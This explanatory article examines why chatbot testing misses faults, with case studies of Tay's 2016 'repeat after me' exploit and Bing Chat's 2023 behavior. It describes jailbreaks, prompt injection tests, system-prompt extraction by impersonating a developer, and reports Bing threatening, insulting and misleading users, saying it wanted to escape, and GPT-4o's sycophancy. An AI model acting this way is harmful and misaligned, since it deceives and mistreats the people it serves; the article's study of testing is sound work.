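# Chatbot releases that revealed behavior missed in testing

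## How chatbots are tested before release

A chatbot is a computer program that holds conversations with people, usually in writing. Companies test their chatbots before releasing them to the public, but some have still misbehaved badly within days of a release or an update. Microsoft's Tay posted racist messages on Twitter within a day of its launch in March 2016. Bing Chat, also from Microsoft, threatened some of its first users in February 2023. In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind OpenAI's ChatGPT, made it flatter people so heavily that OpenAI withdrew the update within days. Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, published antisemitic posts in July 2025. In each case, the developer had either not found the behavior or not stopped it before it reached the public.

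### How a chatbot is made

Developers build current chatbots in stages. In the first, pre-training, a neural network (a large mathematical function with adjustable connections) processes billions or trillions of examples of text and other material over weeks or months, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). The resulting language model can continue almost any text plausibly but is poor at conversation. To improve its conversation, developers then do post-training. They train the model on examples of good answers and then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses to a prompt, the developer's software rates them, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make highly rated responses more likely.

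The score behind those ratings is a reward signal, and a developer normally combines several. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists signals for whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow the company's written rules for model behavior, and whether users like them. The choice of signals and the weight given to each shape how the finished model behaves. Because nobody programs that behavior line by line, a developer has to test the model to find out what the training produced. Models trained on human approval sometimes become sycophantic, telling users what pleases them at the expense of truth or the users' interests.

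The developer then builds a product around the model, with filters, a system prompt, and perhaps a web search. The system prompt is the developer's standing instructions, which the software places before the user's messages. The developer can rewrite it in minutes without retraining the model. The software usually picks each word partly at random, so a prompt that produces a good answer in one test can produce a bad one later.

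Microsoft launched Tay a year before researchers published the transformer, the network design used in most current models. This account of training therefore does not describe how Tay worked, but the questions about testing still apply to it.

### The usual tests

Pre-deployment testing covers everything a developer does to check a chatbot's behavior before the public can use it. It generally starts with offline evaluations, in which the developer runs a fixed set of prompts through the model and scores the answers without involving real users. The prompts might be a thousand mathematics problems, or a few hundred requests for advice with a second model grading the answers. The great advantage of an offline evaluation is that the developer can give the same prompts to last month's model and this month's and see what got worse.

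A developer who relies on a test score assumes that users will ask roughly what the test writers asked, in roughly the same form. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) reports that measured safety can differ by about 5 to 20 percentage points between multiple-choice and open-ended versions of a test. Few people use the multiple-choice format when talking to a chatbot. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, adds that many test prompts are an unrepresentative sample of possible inputs, because people invented them or chose them as likely to cause failures. It also warns that a model's recognition that it is being tested, called evaluation awareness, may change its behavior.

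Safety evaluations are mostly run offline, and a bad enough result holds up the release. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026), the safety-testing document published with the company's flagship model, describes a large current set of these evaluations. One part consists of difficult conversations from production traffic, meaning users' real conversations with a released model. OpenAI built this part around cases that its existing models handled badly, and it warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic. The scores can therefore be used to compare models on hard cases, but not to estimate how often an ordinary user will get a bad answer.

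The Astra set also includes a fixed collection of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model to ignore its safety training. Attacker programs wrote them, and half came from a program whose output OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training, so that the model could not pass just by having practiced against it. Another test places malicious instructions in third-party content, such as a web page, to see whether the model follows them instead of doing what the user wanted. Resistance to these instructions rose from 96.23 to 99.79 percent with Astra, so about two in every thousand attacks still succeeded.

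OpenAI ran the difficult conversations and the jailbreaks on the model without its surrounding safeguards. This is a sensible way to measure the model, but it may miss faults in how the model, the system prompt and the search tool work together. Safety evaluations are also based on the assumption that harm will come mainly from users who ask for something forbidden, or from topics that the developer already regards as dangerous.

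Red teaming is the deliberate attempt, by people or programs, to make a model misbehave before release. Unlike a fixed set of prompts, a red team can follow up on odd behavior. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI recruits outside experts, gives them access to a version of the model, and turns their findings into repeatable tests. In the paper's best example, red teamers found that the speech version of GPT-4o sometimes answered in an imitation of the user's voice, an unintended behavior that a test writer could easily have failed to anticipate.

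Programs can do some of the same work. In the multi-turn attacks on Astra (a turn is one message and its reply), the attacker reads each answer and changes its approach, and the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any allowed attempt. This standard is severe because an attack that works one time in a hundred will probably succeed at least once in a hundred tries.

What red teams find depends on what the developer asks them to test. Ahmad and colleagues recommend that each area of testing start from a hypothesis about who might harm whom, and internal staff usually set the first priorities. A campaign organized around weapons, fraud and hate speech focuses on malicious users and may never examine what happens to a lonely person who means no harm. Red teaming is also expensive, and it examines only one version of a product that developers keep changing. Even a clean result deserves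 caution. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that red teams often overlook faults, particularly when they have limited access or resources, and that their membership and instructions affect what they find.

Expert spot checks are much less formal. Staff who know the product talk freely with the new model and judge how it behaves. OpenAI staff call these sessions "vibe checks". A good tester can notice a change of tone that nobody wrote a test for. But the method depends on a few employees encountering, in hours or days of conversation, the same behavior the public will. It also produces only an impression, which is easy to discount when the other test results are numbers.

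In a limited preview, the developer releases the chatbot to a small group of outside users before the general release. These users have their own purposes and return over several days, so a preview can expose problems that take an hour of conversation to develop. They are usually volunteers or invited guests, so the developer has to assume that enthusiasts resemble the later public and will report what goes wrong. OpenAI announced in May 2025 that it planned to add an opt-in preview phase before some launches.

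The last step is an A/B test, in which the developer gives a small share of users the new version and compares their ratings and use with everyone else's. Part of the public is already using the new version at this stage, so the prompts are real. The developer measures thumbs up and thumbs down, preferences between two answers shown side by side, and how much people use the product. These measures will probably detect a change that users dislike, but their weakness is that a change users enjoy will register as an improvement even if it is bad for them.

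### What changes at release

With all of these methods, the test users and their prompts differ somewhat from those the chatbot encounters after release. This difference between the inputs in testing and the inputs in use is called distribution shift, and with public chatbots it has several sources.

The simplest reason tests miss faults is that a chatbot receives far more messages after release than during testing. By mid-2025 people were sending ChatGPT more than 2.5 billion messages a day, according to United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*. At that volume, a fault in one reply per million would appear about 2,500 times a day, but a test of ten thousand prompts would probably miss it.

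Conversations also run longer on some subjects than on others. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) reports average lengths from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations that users agreed to share. Greetings and chitchat averaged 1.05 turns, translation 1.35, relationships and personal reflection 2.96, and tutoring and health and self-care 3.13 each. These averages are modest, and they reveal little about the few people who have very long conversations. Still, single-prompt tests fit translation much better than they fit personal advice, where a bad answer can do more damage.

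People use chatbots for purposes that a test writer at a software company might not guess, and those purposes change over time, so even a test set that matched public use perfectly at launch would gradually become less representative. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, found that messages unrelated to work grew from 53 percent of use in June 2024 to 73 percent in June 2025. A later paper with the same main title, *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), found that personal use made up most conversations in all four countries it examined, from 55.0 percent in Nigeria to 63.7 percent in Brazil. Health was a leading personal topic in all four, while religious questions were prominent in Pakistan and self-reflection in Brazil. In the conversations that *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) examines, participants began with a narrow set of uses and gradually brought more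 sensitive matters, including mental health.

Members of the public also have more varied motives than testers. Staff and invited testers work to a brief, whereas the public includes people who are bored, in distress, or trying to embarrass the company. One crowd-sourced effort cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* collected over 60,000 successful attacks on leading models. Few companies could employ a red team of comparable size.

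A chatbot with access to web search or social media takes in live content, so its replies can depend on pages written after testing, which no fixed set of prompts can include. News events have a similar but milder effect, because people start asking about things that did not exist when the developer wrote the tests. Williams and colleagues also list new third-party tools and the seasons among the causes of changes in how people use chatbots.

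Developers know about the gap, and some have narrowed it. OpenAI's *Deployment Simulation* notes that many of the company's evaluations already come from production traffic. Real prompts help, but those selected for difficulty, such as the hard conversations in the Astra set, don't represent typical use.

### Four ways to miss a behavior

People can mean different things when they say testing "missed" a behavior, and the remedy depends on which they mean. The four examples below are invented.

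For example, a travel agency tests its chatbot for wrong prices and rude answers before release. After launch, customers ask whether a region is safe for a woman traveling alone, and the chatbot reassures every one of them. The chatbot's perfect test score did not reveal this behavior because none of the test prompts covered personal safety.

A pharmacy's staff test its chatbot for wrong doses with 2,000 questions, but they miss an error that is too rare for a test of that size. The chatbot misplaces a decimal point in one of every 50,000 answers about doses, so the staff have about a 4 percent chance of seeing the error even once.

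A tester may notice a problem before release and be overruled. For example, a tester at a tutoring company might report that the new version of its chatbot keeps urging tired children to do one more exercise. With the school term starting on Monday, her manager might read the report and still release the chatbot.

Tests before release can miss a behavior because a later change introduces it. For example, a supermarket's chatbot might pass every test in March. In April, the marketing team adds a line to the system prompt to promote a wine offer, and the chatbot starts suggesting Rioja to parents planning a child's birthday party. The March results were accurate, but they applied to the chatbot before its prompt changed.

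Better tests would have helped both the travel agency and the pharmacy, but they needed different ones. The agency needed prompts that its own staff had not thought up, from outside red teamers or real customers. Repeating its old set ten times would not have helped. The pharmacy had the right questions but needed far more of them, or some way to concentrate on the risky ones.

The tutoring company's testing worked, but the decision to release the chatbot was wrong. Another evaluation would only have given the same manager a second note. The company needed a rule about who could stop a release and on what evidence. The supermarket could have caught the wine problem with its existing tests if it had required someone to rerun them after any change to the system prompt.

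Real cases do not always fit neatly into one of these four categories. A tester may report only that the new version feels wrong, which falls somewhere between a behavior that nobody tested for and one that somebody saw. If an A/B test exposes thousands of users to a fault that none of its measures record, the fault still counts as an untested behavior. Outsiders also have trouble telling the four categories apart, because the misbehavior looks the same to users in every case. They depend on what the developer chooses to publish about its tests, internal warnings and later changes, and companies differ widely in how much they disclose.

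## Tay in March 2016

Microsoft published little about how it tested Tay. But Tay's failures were public, so outsiders could reconstruct much of what happened from its posts and from the message boards where users discussed them.

Microsoft's research division and the team behind its Bing search engine built the chatbot Tay for Americans aged 18 to 24, whom the company considered the main users of mobile chat services. It ran on Twitter and on the messaging services Kik and GroupMe. Snopes (2016) reported that Microsoft's website described Tay as research on "conversational understanding" and told users that it would get smarter the more they chatted with it. The company also wanted it to be fun. *Talking to Bots* (Neff and Nagy, 2016) describes Tay as having the manner of a young American woman and says that it told jokes, shared horoscopes, played games and commented on selfies. Microsoft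 had trained it partly on banter by improvisational comedians.

### Sixteen hours online

Tay began posting on Twitter on the morning of Wednesday, March 23, 2016. It stopped shortly after midnight, according to Quartz's *Microsoft’s AI millennial chatbot became a racist jerk*, and Neff and Nagy put its time online at sixteen hours. MIT Technology Review's *Why Microsoft Accidentally Unleashed a Neo-Nazi Sexbot* (2016), published on March 24, reported more than 96,000 tweets, or about 100 a minute over the sixteen hours. Neff and Nagy found about 93,000 at the end of April, probably because Microsoft had deleted many offensive posts in the meantime.

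The most detailed record of those hours is on the blog Exploring Possibility Space (2016), where Russell Thomas, then a doctoral student in computational social science, traced the attack. At 11:00, people on /pol/, a board of the website 4chan whose members enjoy provoking the public, started discussing Tay. They goaded it more or less at random for nearly six hours but, in Thomas's judgment, did not corrupt it. At about 16:50, a Twitter user discovered by accident that Tay would obey "repeat after me". Five minutes later, someone posted directions and an example on 4chan. If Thomas's times and Quartz's are in the same time zone (neither names one), Tay kept running for about seven more hours.

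Tay's posts praised Hitler, expressed hatred of Jews, called for a race war and claimed that the moon landings were a hoax. By the next morning, Ingram (2016) had reported that Tay had denied the Holocaust and insulted Zoe Quinn, a prominent game developer. Quinn, already a target of online harassment, posted a screenshot of the insult. Microsoft deleted many of the posts, blocked some of the users who had provoked them, and took Tay offline.

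A week later, Microsoft accidentally put Tay back online during testing. The chatbot got stuck in a loop, replying to itself and several other accounts. According to Fortune (2016), it posted "You are too fast, please take a rest" several times a second and flooded the feeds of more than 200,000 followers. Hostile users did not cause this failure. The incident suggests that Microsoft was testing software that could still post to the live account.

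### Dictated and undictated posts

To use the repeat function, a user typed "repeat after me", waited for Tay to agree, and then typed a sentence, which Tay posted word for word. BuzzFeed News' *How The Internet Turned Microsoft's AI Chatbot Into A Neo-Nazi* reproduced an exchange in which a user tried to draw an anti-Semitic remark out of Tay in ordinary conversation. Tay declined to discuss the subject. The user then switched to the repeat function, and Tay posted the remark. Whatever safeguard had made Tay decline evidently did not cover dictated text.

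Users then published screenshots of Tay's last message alone, which made it look as if the chatbot had volunteered an opinion. It is therefore hard to say how many of the offensive posts were dictated. The flyingpenguin blog post *Repeat After Me* (2016) claims that almost all of them were, based on tens of thousands of tweets its author reviewed. He released only a small, non-random sample, so nobody can check the proportion. The Verge's *Twitter taught Microsoft's AI chatbot to be a racist asshole* (2016) concluded more cautiously from Tay's tweets that many of the nastiest came from copying users, but that some of the stranger ones were unprompted.

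The best-known reply that no user had dictated came when someone asked Tay whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist. Tay answered that he had "learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism". Thomas considered this ordinary machine-made nonsense, produced by filling a familiar sentence pattern with words from related topics. In another case, a user asked whether the Holocaust had happened, and Tay replied that it was made up.

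The photo feature also produced some offensive posts. Tay could circle a face in a user's picture and put a caption over it that the user had not written, and users sent it pictures of Hitler.

In Exploring Possibility Space's *Microsoft #TAYFAIL Smoking Gun* (2016), Thomas also traced the repeat function to AIML, a language for writing chatbot rules that was already popular in chat rooms in the late 1990s. He suspected that Microsoft's developers had reused an old set of rules and failed to remove the repeat function. Thomas had no access to Tay's code and acknowledged that he might be wrong. If he was right, a conventional rule produced the worst posts, and learning from users had little to do with them.

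### How Tay learned

Most press reports took the opposite view, that Tay became racist because it learned from racist users. Microsoft had encouraged this view by advertising a chatbot that improved with conversation, and the company's first statement after the attack blamed some of the inappropriate responses on learning. eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* described Tay as first parroting users and later generating offensive posts of its own.

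There is little public evidence that Tay learned phrases users dictated to it and reused them later. Thomas at first wrote that dictated phrases had entered Tay's language system and become available for reuse, but he withdrew the claim after searching for a dictated phrase that turned up again later and finding none. His timeline is also evidence against fast learning, since nearly six hours of trolling had little visible effect before anyone found the repeat function.

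Outsiders know about Tay's design mostly from descriptions of XiaoIce, the Chinese chatbot whose technology Microsoft used to build Tay. Neff and Nagy write that both programs stored examples of past conversations, searched them for situations like the current one, and ranked the possible answers. Such a system could store one user's message and later send it as a reply to someone else, but the same reply could also come from material that Microsoft had collected before launch. According to one commentary that Thomas links to, Tay was toxic before the public had spoken to it, because Microsoft had not cleaned the tweets used to train it.

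Learning from users can make a chatbot offensive. Thomas quotes a developer whose bot became racist within a day or two of going online, and who traced the change to a single vitriolic user in its logs. A chatbot can also draw on hostile material without any lasting change to its model, as Grok did with extremist posts in 2025. Nobody outside Microsoft can say how much either process contributed to the posts that users did not dictate to Tay.

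Microsoft has the logs that could show where Tay got the offensive replies that nobody had dictated. If these replies became more common over the sixteen hours, Tay was probably learning them from users. A steady rate from the first hour would point to the training data. Microsoft has never published those logs, Tay's code, its test results, or an explanation of how quickly a user's message could affect what Tay told other people. It has not said whether the repeat function was deliberate, or whether anyone on the team knew about it before launch.

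### What Microsoft had tested

Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft Research, apologized on March 25 in Microsoft's *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016). He wrote that the team had built "a lot of filtering" and run extensive user studies with diverse groups. It had also stress-tested Tay under a variety of conditions to make talking to it "a positive experience". Once the team was comfortable with the results, it turned to Twitter to reach more people, expecting Tay to improve as they talked to it. Some of those people then carried out what Lee called a coordinated attack, exploiting a vulnerability in Tay. He said the team had prepared for many types of abuse but had made "a critical oversight for this specific attack".

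Tay had filters, but they were patchy. Microsoft employees told BuzzFeed News that Tay had some protection against vulgarity. It also gave prepared answers about Eric Garner, who died in 2014 after a New York police officer put him in a chokehold. A day after the launch, Caroline Sinders, who designed and tested chatbots for a living, complained in *Microsoft’s Tay is an Example of Bad Design* (2016) that Microsoft had not done the same for rape, domestic violence or Gamergate, an online harassment campaign against women in the games industry. Thomas, writing two days after her, found a rule for Gamergate. One of them may have been mistaken, or Microsoft may have added the rule after the trouble started.

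The user studies could not make up for gaps in the filters, because volunteers have agreed to help and usually know that a researcher will read the conversation. A volunteer who discovered Tay's repeat function would probably have dictated something harmless, such as a tongue twister, and told the researchers that Tay was fun. By the standard Lee described, that session would have been a success. The fault becomes visible only when someone dictates a sentence that Microsoft would hate to publish, and a polite volunteer has no reason to do that.

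Recruiting diverse volunteers does not solve this problem, because Microsoft could have balanced its groups by age, sex, region and race and still chosen only people who wished the project well.

Hostile users also had an advantage in numbers that separate interviews could not reproduce. When hundreds of people try things at random, only one has to succeed and tell the others. On March 23 that took five minutes. Volunteers in a user study generally don't share their discoveries, so each starts from nothing. They also lack an audience. On Twitter, anyone who got Tay to praise Hitler could show off a screenshot with a Microsoft product's name at the top, and others who saw it joined in.

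### The evidence from XiaoIce

Lee also explained in his statement why Microsoft was optimistic. XiaoIce had been available in China since May 2014, and he said 40 million people were using it. Motherboard observed that XiaoIce had never faced the kind of abuse Tay did.

XiaoIce had so many users that even a rare fault should have surfaced if ordinary conversation could trigger it, but its conversations were quite unlike Tay's. Zhou, Li and Gao (2018), in *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot*, describe a companion intended to meet people's need for communication, affection and social belonging. Its designers tuned it for long-term engagement, and its conversations averaged 23 turns per session. People talked to it about heartbreak and losing their jobs. Someone who confides in a chatbot wants a kind answer and gains nothing by making it repeat a Nazi slogan.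 If few people ever attacked XiaoIce, its clean record is weak evidence of how it would have withstood an attack.

Neff and Nagy point out that the setting also differed, because the Chinese networks were less public than Twitter, which had an established culture of harassment and pranks. They write that the same code behaved well in China and turned into a "racist sociopath" in front of American users. But their account of the code rests on press reports, and the two chatbots cannot have been identical. Tay needed English conversations to draw on and its own list of sensitive American subjects, neither of which had been through two years of use in China.

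Lee presented the launch as an experiment on whether a chatbot like XiaoIce would be "just as captivating in a radically different cultural environment". So Microsoft knew that Tay might not repeat XiaoIce's success. Judging by his wording, the risk it had in mind was that Americans would find Tay boring.

### Whether the attack was foreseeable

Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky (2017) make the fullest argument that Microsoft should have expected trouble, in *Why We Should Have Seen That Coming*. Their argument concerns what they call learning software, which changes its own program in response to its interactions. Developers can usually trace an error in an ordinary program to a particular piece of code, because the program stays the same after release. A learning program keeps changing, so its developers cannot be confident how it will behave later. Miller and colleagues conclude that developers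 should expect unforeseen behavior and guard against it before release, even if they cannot say what form it will take. The same three researchers had argued in 2008 that not knowing how a program will eventually behave does not excuse the people who deploy it.

They also propose several safeguards. Microsoft should have begun with volunteers in a controlled setting, regulated what they said to Tay, and recorded how its responses changed. A body like a university's institutional review board, which approves experiments on people, should have reviewed the plan. Staff should also have monitored Tay closely for at least the first 24 hours.

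The argument is a good case for caution, but it does not fit the evidence about Tay very well. If a fixed rule caused the worst posts, Tay would have published them even with its learning switched off. Conventional software testing, which Miller and colleagues consider inadequate for learning programs, would then have been the right tool. Their volunteers would also have had the same weakness as Microsoft's, since people who opt in to an experiment tend to cooperate with it.

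Monitoring is the strongest proposal from Miller and colleagues because it does not require anyone to predict the attack. They claim that it would have kept every offensive post from the public, which is true only if staff had approved each post before it went out. This was feasible, since nine people could have kept up with 100 posts a minute at five seconds per post, and Microsoft could easily have paid for enough shifts to cover the first day.

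People who worked with chatbots made a simpler case, based on what was widely known about Twitter. Sinders argued that people always try to find out where a machine breaks, and that a company releasing a chatbot on a platform notorious for harassment of women had to design for that. Bryson (2016) wrote in *Bot authoring is not tool building* that Tay fell below the established state of the art. WGBH (2016) noted that developers usually taught chatbots not to repeat words such as "Hitler" and "genocide". Neff and Nagy cite work from 2001 in which De Angeli, Johnson and Coventry had already found users being rude and domineering toward chatbots.

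Lee answered this sort of criticism in advance, writing that no company can fully predict how people will misuse a system without learning from mistakes, and that developers need to work with many people, often in public. That is true in general but a poor excuse for missing a three-word command. However, all these critics wrote after the attack, when it was easy to call it obvious, so it is fairer to ask what a competent tester could have found on March 22.

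### Tests that were possible in 2016

The simplest test would have started with a list of every command that Tay obeyed, which its developers could have compiled from their own rules. A tester would then have tried each command with a few sentences that Microsoft would never want to publish, such as a slur, a threat and a Nazi slogan. Tay would have failed if any of them had appeared in its reply. One person could have done this in an afternoon, without volunteers or any knowledge of how 4chan operates.

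A tester who could not see Tay's rules might have discovered the repeat command almost as quickly by trying tricks that worked on older chatbots. Thomas found both "repeat after me" and "repeat this" in the rules for ALICE, a prize-winning chatbot of the previous generation.

The exchange in BuzzFeed News suggests another easy test. Testers would pick a subject that Tay refuses to discuss in conversation, then try to get an offensive post about it through every other feature. This would have exposed the repeat function again, and probably the photo captions too.

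Fixing the repeat function alone would have prevented much of the damage. The same hostile users had been attacking Tay on the same platform for nearly six hours before anyone found the function, and Microsoft had seen no need to withdraw the chatbot. Without the function, Microsoft might still have had to withdraw Tay eventually, but perhaps not on the first night.

Neither test would have predicted Tay's reply about Ricky Gervais. The question was innocent, and a tester would have had to come across it among countless possible questions about celebrities. A crude word filter would still have caught the reply, because it contained Hitler's name. Any sensible list of test questions would have included one about the Holocaust, so a tester had a fair chance of seeing Tay's reply to it before launch. But a filter that looked only for forbidden words would have let that reply through, since "it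 was made up" contains none.

Anything that Tay learned after its release would have been even harder to find, because a test on March 22 could examine the program only as it was that day. Microsoft could have fed a private copy of Tay several days' worth of hostile tweets and then repeated the test questions. How much that would have revealed depends on how fast Tay learned from its users.

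## Bing Chat in February 2023

In February 2023, Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine, Bing. It was the company's next chatbot for an international public after Tay, and Microsoft had built it with Tay in mind. *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’* (Mollman, 2023) reports that Kevin Scott, the company's chief technology officer, said on a podcast that month that Microsoft had needed to solve the problems behind Tay so that it would not make similar mistakes again. Unlike the trolls who had set out to ruin Tay, some of the users who got abuse from Bing Chat had only asked it a question and disagreed with the answer.

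Bing Chat ran on GPT-4, a language model that Microsoft's partner OpenAI did not release under its own name until March. For each message, Microsoft's software sent the model the user's words, the recent conversation, the top search results and a system prompt, which Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023) calls a "metaprompt".

### From the launch to the turn limit

Microsoft launched the new Bing on February 7, 2023, as a limited preview with a waiting list. A little over a week later, it had testers in more than 169 countries.

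The first faults outsiders noticed were factual. Dmitri Brereton checked the examples in Microsoft's launch demonstration and found that Bing had made up many of the figures in its summary of the clothing company Gap's finances. Then people came off the waiting list and began posting screenshots. Several appear in *Bing* (Willison, 2023), a blog post from February 15.

On February 12, a Reddit user asked where the new *Avatar* film was showing. Bing answered that the film would not come out until December 2022. When the user pointed out that it was 2023, Bing replied that it was 2022 and that the user's phone might have a virus. Bing eventually wrote "You have not been a good user" and demanded an apology, with a button for the user to click. Another Reddit user asked Bing to recall an earlier conversation. Bing produced a blank box, wrote that it felt sad and scared, and asked why it had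 to be Bing Search.

Marvin von Hagen, a student in Munich, obtained the system prompt by pretending to be an OpenAI developer. The prompt included the chatbot's codename, Sydney, and an instruction not to disclose it. Von Hagen posted about this on Twitter. When he later asked Bing for its honest opinion of him, it searched the web, found his posts, called him a potential threat and said, "I will not harm you unless you harm me first".

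Nobody independently verified these screenshots at the time. Willison thought they were probably genuine because they resembled one another and because other people, including the technology writer Ben Thompson, had seen similar behavior. He trusted the leaked prompt because several people had extracted nearly the same text by different methods.

Microsoft published an account of the first week, *The new Bing & Edge*, on February 15. That week, the *New York Times* put its columnist Kevin Roose's conversation with Bing on the front page. The chatbot had told Roose that its name was Sydney, that it wanted to escape from the search engine, that it loved him, and that he was not happily married.

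By February 17, Microsoft was considering a limit on the length of conversations, as Prakash (2023) reported in *Microsoft may limit how long people can talk to its ChatGPT-powered Bing*. It soon limited users to 5 turns per session and 50 turns per day. Bing also began to answer questions about Sydney or its feelings by saying it preferred not to continue the conversation.

### Microsoft's two explanations

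In a post about Bing Chat's first week, Microsoft wrote that in sessions of 15 or more questions, Bing could become repetitive or be provoked into replies that were unhelpful or not in the tone its designers intended. The company explained that very long sessions could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and that the model sometimes adopted the user's tone.

Both explanations make sense given how the product worked. A language model continues the text it receives, and in a long session much of that text is the earlier conversation, including the model's own replies. The system prompt and the latest question make up a shrinking share of it. If the conversation has turned into a quarrel, more quarreling is a plausible continuation.

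But the explanations don't fit some of the published conversations well. Willison quotes or describes twelve messages from the *Avatar* user, and Bing replied to the eighth by complaining that the user was wasting its time. He chose highlights, so the full conversation may have been longer, but the trouble probably began well before the fifteenth question. The user's tone doesn't explain the trouble either, because the user contradicted Bing without insulting it and at one point asked how to help it believe them.

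In the conversation about memory, the user sent only five messages, all neutral. Bing threatened von Hagen in reply to what appears to have been his first message, although it was a leading question about whether Bing's rules mattered more than not harming him. The five-turn limit would have cut off the *Avatar* argument before it became nasty, but it would have allowed both of the other exchanges in full.

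Roose's long conversation fits Microsoft's account much better. The limit was still a reasonable emergency measure, because Microsoft could introduce it without retraining the model and it affected few of the people who only wanted to search. The company told Prakash that 90 percent of conversations had fewer than 15 messages.

That figure also means that about one conversation in ten had 15 messages or more. If Microsoft counted Bing's replies as messages, 15 messages would be only seven or eight questions. The company said in its post that most users would not run into the problem, because it took a lot of prompting. This may have been true, since many long conversations presumably went well. But long conversations were common enough that a test of single questions would have missed a substantial part of how people used the product.

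Microsoft also admitted that it had not "fully" envisioned people using the chatbot for "social entertainment". It had strong reasons to expect this. People in China had been confiding in its chatbot XiaoIce for years, and Microsoft had instructed Sydney, in a system prompt that later leaked, to be "positive, interesting, entertaining and engaging". Willison suggested, half seriously, that this instruction might explain Sydney's behavior.

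In Microsoft's defense, XiaoIce was a companion from the start and Bing was a search engine, and a team building a search engine will naturally test whether it finds things. But after screenshots of Sydney began circulating, some people surely joined the waiting list to talk to Sydney rather than to search for information about vacuum cleaners or Gap's earnings.

The ratings Microsoft collected gave little sign of the problem. Microsoft reported that 71 percent of users had given the AI-powered answers a thumbs up. It also mentioned "a few 2 hour chat sessions" and described the chatbot's new social use as a sign that the product was finding its market. A few terrible answers barely change an overall approval rate, and people who enjoy provoking a chatbot may well approve of its worst replies.

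### What Microsoft had tested

Microsoft described its testing of Bing Chat before launch in much more detail than it had for Tay. According to Microsoft's document on responsible AI, last updated in April 2023, the company began exploring GPT-4 in the late summer of 2022. It worked with OpenAI to red-team the model extensively without added safeguards, and testers tried to produce harmful responses and find ways to misuse it.

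A team of experts from several disciplines then red-teamed the Bing product itself, in what Microsoft calls "numerous rounds", before the limited preview. Microsoft says this helped it understand how "adversarial actors" could exploit the system. Other testers looked for shortcomings without posing as attackers, which the company calls non-adversarial stress-testing.

Microsoft also simulated conversations with Bing. Its experts wrote templates for conversations that might lead to harmful content, and a program used the templates to generate the user's messages. GPT-4 then labeled the conversations, following guidelines that Microsoft had adapted from those its expert linguists used. Staff revised these guidelines until GPT-4's labels agreed well with human ones. Microsoft used the labels to calculate how well Bing avoided harmful content, and it could repeat the measurement whenever the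 product changed.

Microsoft does not make clear how much of this system was running by February 7. But its president, Brad Smith, said its teams had built "bespoke measurement pipelines" as part of their assessment before release (quoted in Matsakis, 2023, *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft’s rogue chatbot ‘Sydney’*).

Even a complete version of the software would probably have missed the *Avatar* argument. The templates started from harms that experts had in mind, and nobody looking for harmful content would write one about a person who wants to see a film. Even if such an argument had come up in testing, the software might have recorded it as harmless. Microsoft's examples of problematic content include violence, self-harm, hateful speech and text about illegal activities, and accusing someone of being a bad user does not clearly fit any of them.

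The stress-testers had a better chance of finding the fault, because a tester who uses the product normally can end up in an argument with it. Microsoft has not said how many there were, how long they talked to Bing or what they reported. It says it learned "during the preview period" that very long sessions could produce replies in the wrong tone, which it calls conversational drift. If that account is accurate, Microsoft either had not found the fault before the launch or had not understood how serious it was.

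Microsoft seems to have learned from Tay mainly to prepare for attackers. This was useful in February 2023, when people attacked Bing Chat, and von Hagen's deception was the sort that red teams look for. But the company had no comparable description of what ordinary users might do that would make the chatbot act upset, or of how it might then treat them.

### The complaint from India

On November 23, 2022, Deepa Gupta, a user in India, started a thread on Microsoft's support forum titled *This AI chatbot "Sidney" is misbehaving*. This was a week before OpenAI released ChatGPT and eleven weeks before Microsoft released the new Bing. Ben Schmidt, an executive at the information-mapping company Nomic, spotted the thread, and Willison linked to it on February 20, 2023.

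Gupta wrote that the chatbot became rude after she compared it to a robot named Sophia. When she warned she might report it, the chatbot replied that nobody would listen to or believe her, and that she was "irrelevant and doomed". When she mentioned sharing screenshots, it called her "delusional or paranoid". It also told her it was perfect and did not learn or change from her feedback.

Another user wrote in the forum that Microsoft should either remove the bot or fix it completely. The customer service representative who replied was not sure what the post was about and asked whether it concerned Bing.

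Microsoft later took the forum down, but an archived copy of the thread documents the complaint. It is less certain that the chatbot produced those exact words, because Gupta typed or pasted them herself and Mollman could not confirm them independently. Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of the AI industry, first suspected a hoax and then decided that it was not one. The date strongly supports his conclusion, because a hoaxer in November would have had to guess how Bing Chat would behave in February, including the wording of its insults and a codename that Microsoft was keeping secret.

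Microsoft did not comment on Gupta's exchange when Mollman asked about it, but it confirmed the test in India. A spokesperson called Sydney "an old codename" for a chat feature "based on earlier models", which the company had begun testing in India in late 2020. She said insights from that work had helped to inform the new Bing.

This reply gives the year the tests began but does not identify the model running two years later, so it is unclear how much Gupta's chatbot had in common with the one Roose used. Calling the codename "old" was also a little misleading, because the system prompt that von Hagen extracted in February 2023 still used it. If Gupta's chatbot did run on an earlier model, the complaint was weaker evidence about the new product, but still a good reason to check whether the new model behaved the same way.

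Microsoft's executives also gave a different impression of what they had learned from the tests. Mikhail Parakhin, who ran the company's advertising and web services, claimed on Twitter on February 19 that a year of running Sydney in several markets had brought in "literally zero negative feedback" of this kind. According to Matsakis, Parakhin later conceded that his team's analysis seemed to have missed some cases. Bloomberg reported that Microsoft had spent months tuning its models to fix aggressive responses that dated back to November. If the complaints prompted this work, it is hard to see why Parakhin did not know about them.

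His concession is the best available evidence of what happened inside Microsoft. The company was collecting and analyzing feedback but missed a thread on its own website. Matsakis was willing to forgive executives for not reading a few forum posts, but she thought they should have known how easily chatbots go wrong.

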